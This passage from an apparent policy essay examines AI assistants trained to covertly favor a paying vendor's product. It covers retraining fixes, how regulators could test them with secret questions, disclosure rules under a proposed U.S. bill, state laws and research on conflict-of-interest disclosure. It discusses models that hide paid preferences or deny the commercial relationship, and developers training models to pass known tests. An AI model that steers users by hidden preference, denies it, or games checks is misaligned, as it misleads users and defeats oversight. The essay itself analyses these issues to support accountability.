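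The cleanest repair is to return to the checkpoint from before the deal and repeat any later training without the vendor's material. That could be expensive if months of unrelated improvements had followed. Training the current model to recommend X less often would be cheaper, but it might not undo all the damage. Suppose the developer of the toy model penalizes X until its share falls from 69% back to 20%. The penalty leaves the ratio between Y and Z unchanged, and the original training had reduced Y's share proportionally more than Z's. Y would end up with about 45% and Z with about 35%, compared with 50% and 30% before the deal, so Y would still be missing about a tenth of its original recommendations.

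### Could a regulator check the repair?

In its deletion cases, the FTC has relied heavily on companies' own statements that they complied. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had destroyed models built on children's data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). An executive can swear that a file was deleted, but would have to test a retrained model to know that it no longer favors the vendor.

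With the pre-deal checkpoint, a regulator could compare the two models' answers. The order should require the developer to show that any remaining gap is smaller than a set limit, such as 2 percentage points, because a test that finds no significant difference may have used too few questions. If both models really recommend X 20% of the time, the developer would need about 6,900 answers from each for an 80% chance of passing, which is affordable. The regulator would have to check Y and Z in the same way.

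Choosing the questions is harder. A developer that knows them in advance could train the model to pass, so the regulator should keep them secret. Even with secret questions, the model might still favor the vendor in conversations the test didn't cover, such as when a user mentions a second shop. No published experiment appears to have tested whether retraining removes a paid preference throughout a model. The developer might also have used the old model's answers to train newer models, which could then favor the vendor too.

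Immediately deleting the model that favors the vendor could make checking harder, because the model is also evidence for other regulators and for buyers who sue. A court could instead order the developer to take the model out of service and keep a sealed copy. The Rite Aid order, which requires outside assessments of the company's data security and a yearly certification from its chief executive, is a possible pattern for later releases. A similar order could require an independent tester to examine each new version of the assistant before its release.

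## What would a rule written for trained-in preferences require, and would disclosure work?

A regulator can probably punish a developer for hiding its deal with the vendor of X, but existing rules give the developer little guidance on how to disclose it. The usual method is to put a label next to the ad, which requires someone to know which words are the ad.

In the toy example, a label reading "You are seeing X because its vendor paid" would be wrong for 20 of the 69 shopkeepers who get X. The sentence "The vendor of X paid us to make this assistant recommend X more often" would be true for all 69, because it describes the deal instead of the answer. A workable rule would have to require the second kind of disclosure and specify where it should appear.

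### Four ways to disclose a deal

The developer could attach the sentence to every answer that names X. This is easy because ordinary software can search the answer for the name, and the shopkeeper would see the sentence when it matters. But the sentence would also appear when someone who already owns X asks how to export an invoice, and it would be missing when the assistant talks the shopkeeper out of using a spreadsheet, which helps X without naming it.

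A standing notice would appear with every answer about accounting software, whichever program the assistant recommends, so it would cover the spreadsheet answer. But the developer would need a second model to sort conversations by topic, and the preference can also affect answers about sales tax, which the sorter might not count as accounting software. Putting the notice on every conversation avoids the sorting but soon makes the notice useless. A developer with deals in 40 product categories would have to list 40 vendors or say only that "some companies pay us", the kind of vagueness that got the Robare Group into trouble with the SEC.

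The assistant could also disclose the deal when asked. In the eBook experiment, only 15% of the participants whose chatbot hid its persuasion reported any bias, so few people would ask. This is the easiest duty for an investigator to check, because it takes one typed question. Since the weights may hold no information about the contract, the developer would have to connect the assistant to a list of the company's deals so that it could answer, for example, "Yes, the vendor of X has paid us since April."

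Very few shopkeepers would read a public register of deals, but the makers of Y and Z would, and so would software reviewers and a bank deciding which model to license. A register would also simplify enforcement, because an investigator could prove a violation by finding an unregistered contract, without having to establish what shopkeepers believed.

A sensible rule would probably combine a notice by topic, a truthful answer when asked, and a register. The one bill in Congress written for this problem includes some version of each.

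### What would trigger the AI Advertising Disclosure Act?

In August 2026, U.S. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026). PolicySoup's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* lists it as H.R. 10146, referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

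The announcement, *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), cites a study in which "almost all" models favored sponsored flights over cheaper ones. If that study is the test by Wu and colleagues, "almost all" is a slight overstatement, since 18 of the 23 models did so more than half the time. The National Consumers League and the National Association of Consumer Advocates have endorsed the bill.

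The bill would require a company to disclose a "commercial arrangement" when the assistant mentions a product under the arrangement, or when the arrangement influences general advice, including through a "ranking, or omission". It would also require disclosure when the assistant generates its response using a system prompt, a retrieved source or fine-tuning data that a third party "provided or funded" under the arrangement, or when the response contains an affiliate link or a referral code.

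The fine-tuning clause avoids the hardest problem of proof, which is showing that the training changed a particular answer. It would be enough to show that the model produced the answer using data the vendor supplied or paid for, even if the answer doesn't name X. The word "funded" would cover examples the developer wrote itself with the vendor's money. A reward bonus for naming X isn't fine-tuning data, so the regulator would have to rely on the first two situations and show a link between the deal and the response.

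The clause is also far too broad, because the bill defines a commercial arrangement as any exchange of something valuable, including money or data, that affects what the assistant writes. Developers routinely pay third-party contractors to write example answers for fine-tuning. This fits the definition, since the developer exchanges money for data that influence what the model writes. Read literally, the bill would put a disclosure on nearly every answer from nearly every assistant, including recipes and poems, and the shopkeeper would soon learn to ignore it.

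A court might read the clause more narrowly in light of the bill's title. The FTC could try to do the same in the regulations it would have to issue within 180 days of enactment. Changing the text would be safer. Congress could limit the clause to data from a company whose products the assistant might recommend, or from someone acting for that company.

### How the bill would treat the five cases

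| Case | Result under the bill |
|---|---|
| A: the vendor pays for the preference | The developer must disclose it if it runs the assistant |
| B: the vendor supplies or funds training data | Disclosure required, even if X's share of recommendations stays the same |
| C: the developer sells X itself | Probably no duty |
| D: nobody paid | No duty intended, but contractors' data could trigger one |
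| E: a bank unknowingly licenses a model with a paid preference | The bank may have to disclose a deal it doesn't know about |

The bill is clearest on case B, which is uncertain under the FTC's search guidance and the EU's ban on hidden payment for rank. The bill counts "data" as consideration, so a developer couldn't defend itself by saying it had received only free examples. A vendor that sent in its manuals and asked for nothing in return might still fall outside the definition, because a gift isn't an exchange.

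Case C is the largest gap. The bill's definition of "sponsored content" requires a deal with a third party, and a company that trains its assistant to favor its own accounting software hasn't made one. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, which Amazon expected to generate $10 billion in additional sales. The paper suggests that Amazon may have to show that Rufus doesn't prefer Amazon's own goods. The bill wouldn't require that, although one more line could extend the bill to products that the company or its affiliates sell.

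In case E the bill puts the duty on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the companies that should have it. It applies to whoever "deploys or operates" an assistant for consumer-facing use with more than 50,000 monthly users. A developer that only licenses its model to others isn't covered and has no duty to warn them. If the bank's assistant has enough users, the bank must disclose a contract it has never seen, because the bill makes no exception for companies that don't know. If the bank offers the assistant only to small businesses, it can argue that the use isn't consumer-facing, and then nobody has to tell the shopkeeper anything. A better rule would require the developer to tell the bank about the contract and make the bank responsible for disclosing it from then on.

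However, the bill protects a shopkeeper who uses a general assistant such as ChatGPT better than EU consumer law does, because it covers "a person injured" by a violation, whether that person was buying software for a shop or for a family.

### The registry, the right to ask and the ban on denials

A covered company would have to keep a registry of every outside deal that influences its assistant's output and update it in real time. The FTC would then have an obvious first document to demand. But the registry is internal, so the makers of Y and Z could not check it, and a bank comparing models before buying one would have no right to see it.

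The company must give users "the ability to ask" whether a commercial arrangement affected any response in the conversation. The clause's heading describes this as a requirement to confirm the arrangement, but the text does not expressly require the company to answer, or to base its answer on the registry. The FTC could presumably fix this by regulation.

The ban on denials has a similar gap. A company may not let its tool "instruct" an AI system to deny a commercial relationship when a user directly asks about one. That covers a system prompt telling the model to deny the relationship, and arguably training the model to deny it. It doesn't clearly cover a model that denies the relationship because its training never mentioned the contract, which is the more likely failure with a trained-in preference. Banning all false denials, whatever their cause, would close this gap.

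Another clause forbids companies from presenting sponsored content as "the product of organic AI reasoning". Sponsored content includes any response produced "in whole or in part" because of a deal. This wording fits a trained-in preference quite well, because a regulator could argue that the vendor's training contributed to every recommendation of X, including those the model would have made without it.

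The disclosure must be clear, visible without scrolling, and shown before or alongside the content it concerns, and it must remain when the user saves or shares the chat. It must state the nature of the relationship, for example "paid promotion", but need not name the payer. The shopkeeper can guess who paid when "sponsored" appears under a recommendation of X, but not when it appears under a comparison of three programs, because it could refer to any of them.

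### Who could sue?

Violating the bill would count as breaking an FTC rule. The FTC could then seek penalties for a first knowing violation, which it usually can't do under Section 5 alone, and could obtain refunds more easily. It still couldn't pursue the bank, because the bill doesn't change the FTC's jurisdiction, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could.

An injured person could recover the actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A court could triple the award for a willful or knowing violation. The person would have two years to sue from when they discovered the violation or reasonably could have, which is important when the violation is concealment.

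These damages would help buyers who can't prove that the training caused their recommendation. Those buyers would still have to show that the missing disclosure injured them, so a shopkeeper who is happy with X may have no claim. If a million shopkeepers asked the question and 69% were recommended X without a notice, the developer could owe up to $690 million before tripling. Under the literal reading of the fine-tuning clause, the other 310,000 answers would count too. A company facing that liability for buying ordinary training examples would have good reason to challenge the law in court. Its compelled-speech objection would be stronger if the required notice gave users no information.

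### What the states have done

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. Paid recommendations are not among their main concerns. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the common themes of the laws already passed: telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

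Utah has a law that comes much closer, but it covers only mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* has required the supplier of such a chatbot to label any advertisement in a conversation and disclose any agreement to "promote, advertise, or recommend" the product. If the shopkeeper told a therapy chatbot that the shop's unpaid taxes were keeping them awake, and the chatbot suggested X because X's vendor had paid for the suggestion, the supplier would have to disclose the deal. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can make the supplier give up the money it received.

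The law also forbids the supplier from using what a person types to choose which product to advertise. A model has to process the shopkeeper's words about taxes before it can recommend accounting software. If a paid recommendation counts as an advertisement, this clause may prohibit a trained-in preference even if the recommendation is labeled.

The same reasoning applies to Winters, Williams and Bouffard's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill for all chatbots. It bars companies from processing a chat to choose or customize an advertisement, which it defines to include any statement that promotes a product in exchange for something of value. The drafters had targeted advertising in mind, and the bill's summary mentions Meta's use of chats for that purpose, but they may have also banned paid preferences without intending to. A developer would reply that its model answers a question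 and doesn't "display" anything in exchange for payment.

New Jersey legislators introduced A5607, a version of the model bill, in October 2026. It was still in committee in mid-November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). It would also make providers liable for injuries their chatbots cause, even if the providers took all reasonable care.

In a letter about ads in ChatGPT, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether any existing or planned advertising deal would affect ChatGPT's training or its product recommendations.

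### Does disclosure protect people?

These disclosure duties all assume that people who learn about a conflict of interest can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested that assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of coins in several jars, which they saw briefly from a distance. Each received advice from another student who had examined the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high.

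Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if the conflict stayed secret and about $24 if they knew the estimator would be told. Estimators discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the increase. Their average estimate was about $17 without disclosure and about $18 with it, so the advisers influenced them more when the conflict was disclosed.

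The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and may feel entitled to give biased advice once the listener has been warned. A language model presumably feels no such entitlement, but its developer can train it to exaggerate. Suppose a notice makes one in ten shopkeepers reject a recommendation of X. A developer paid per sale would have an incentive to win back the lost sales by training the model a little harder, until it recommends X 77% of the time instead of 69%.

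Sah, Loewenstein and Cain described another side effect in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). People trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. A shopkeeper consulting an AI assistant alone probably feels little of this pressure.

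Disclosure has not backfired in every experiment. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) put their result in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. This result may be the most relevant to AI developers, who can refuse to sell preferences. A company that has promised that nobody can buy its answers would lose a lot by publishing a contract that shows otherwise. Disclosure could therefore prevent deals even if shopkeepers never read the notices.

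The FTC's own research is more encouraging about labels. For *Blurred Lines* (2017), FTC staff showed 48 people search results and articles that contained ads. Some pages had their original labels, and others had clearer ones that followed the agency's advice. People recognized the ads more often with the clearer labels, though some still missed them. The study was small, and people who recognize an ad may still be swayed by it, as the eBook experiment showed. The improvements also relied on making separate ads stand out from their surroundings, which can't be done with a preference in a model's weights.

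So the evidence supports disclosure mainly as a way to discourage deals and help outsiders find them. There is much less reason to think disclosure would help the shopkeeper choose better software.

### A duty of loyalty for assistants

Some scholars want the company behind an assistant to owe its users a fiduciary duty on any topic they ask about. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that the duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. Under its proposal, an assistant with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, eliminate it or refuse to provide the service. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) would put the duty on developers, who could not let the profit motive drive design choices that "primarily subordinate user welfare".

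A duty of loyalty would protect the shopkeeper in situations that a disclosure law misses. It would cover the developer's own accounting software in case C, since loyalty forbids self-dealing as well as outside payments. It would also cover an assistant that buys X without writing a recommendation where a notice could appear. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* mentions a shopping service that receives a 20% commission on sales, and argues that an agent can be helpful and still disloyal. For example, X might meet all of the shopkeeper's needs when Y would have met them for half the price.

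It also would not matter how the company had created the conflict. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions in a system prompt may breach the duty if they conflict with what the user wants, and the same argument should apply to secret training. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that evidence of AI agents pursuing interests of their own is limited, which is another reason to look at the company's interests.

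The main objection is that the duty's limits are unclear. A free assistant that encourages long conversations or recommends its maker's paid plan also lets the company's interest shape its advice. The word "primarily" would excuse many such choices, and it might excuse a mild preference for X as well. If disclosure satisfies the duty, the shopkeeper again gets a notice. In case E, the bank pays for an assistant partly to sell the bank's services, so a strict duty to users could prevent it from mentioning the bank's own accounts. Financial regulators have spent decades working out what loyalty requires for one kind of product, and courts would have to do the same for products as varied as accounting software, holidays and sauces.

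North Carolina legislators have tried several times to write a duty of loyalty for chatbots. *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 624, then still in committee, would require a license for chatbots that deal substantially with health information and make them put users' best interests first. In 2026 Senator Batch proposed a duty of loyalty for generative AI chatbots in *Amendment House Bill 301*. The UNC School of Government summarizes one North Carolina bill as banning chatbot designs that "significantly conflict" with the best interests of the people who trust them. Training a model to recommend a payday loan to someone in distress would surely violate that ban, but training it to recommend the second-best accounting program might not.

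### A ban, and the airlines' computer screens

Congress could instead forbid developers from accepting anything of value for making a model more likely to recommend a product. US regulators once did something similar for ranking software. By the early 1980s, most US travel agents booked flights through computer systems that airlines owned, chiefly American's Sabre and United's Apollo. Agents usually booked from the first screen of results, so the owners programmed the systems to put their own flights there, and they sold better positions to other airlines. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that American had built its system to display its own flights favorably.

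Cases C and A had already occurred in older software, the airline reservation systems used by travel agents, whose customers also saw no advertisement. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, prohibited the systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights and required them to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. A federal appeals court upheld the rules the next year.

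The owners could still choose criteria that looked neutral but suited their own schedules. The Department of Transportation, which had inherited the rules, let them expire in 2004, after the airlines had sold their systems and travelers could compare flights online. In 2016 the department adopted a milder rule that allows biased flight displays if the seller discloses the bias.

The board's main rule wouldn't work for a language model. A programmer could remove the airline's name from Sabre's ranking formula, but a model's weights have no separate entry for a vendor's name. Brand names also affect recommendations from models whose developers no vendor has paid, so a rule against that effect would outlaw the unpaid assistant in case D along with the paid one in case A. Regulators could instead borrow the other half of the precedent and ban the sale of positions, which depends on contracts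 rather than the model's weights.

Such a ban would remove the need to label trained-in preferences, and the shopkeeper wouldn't have to understand a notice. It need not end free assistants, because developers could still sell separate, labeled ads like those in ChatGPT. It would also require little change today, since no company is known to sell trained-in preferences and OpenAI has promised not to. Congress is already considering a broader ban for minors. The Youth AI Privacy Act would prohibit chatbots from showing them any advertisements, according to Senator Markey's office, and Gluck and Fryc list it as having passed committee.

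One argument against a ban is that it could hurt new companies. If X comes from a small firm that the web hardly mentions, an ordinary model may never recommend it, however good it is. Paying for training might be the firm's best chance against famous rivals, and a ban would leave it with only ads beside the answer. A ban on outside payments would also favor large companies that own both an assistant and the products it recommends, unless the ban covered those products too. Vendors could relabel their payments as data partnerships, so the law would need a test for case B, such as whether the contract or the parties' messages mention recommendations. It would also need an exception for vendors that supply accurate manuals.

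A ban would also be harder to defend under the First Amendment than a disclosure rule. The government could cite the eBook experiment to argue that a notice isn't enough, but nobody has repeated the experiment using a model with a trained-in preference and a notice that names the payer.
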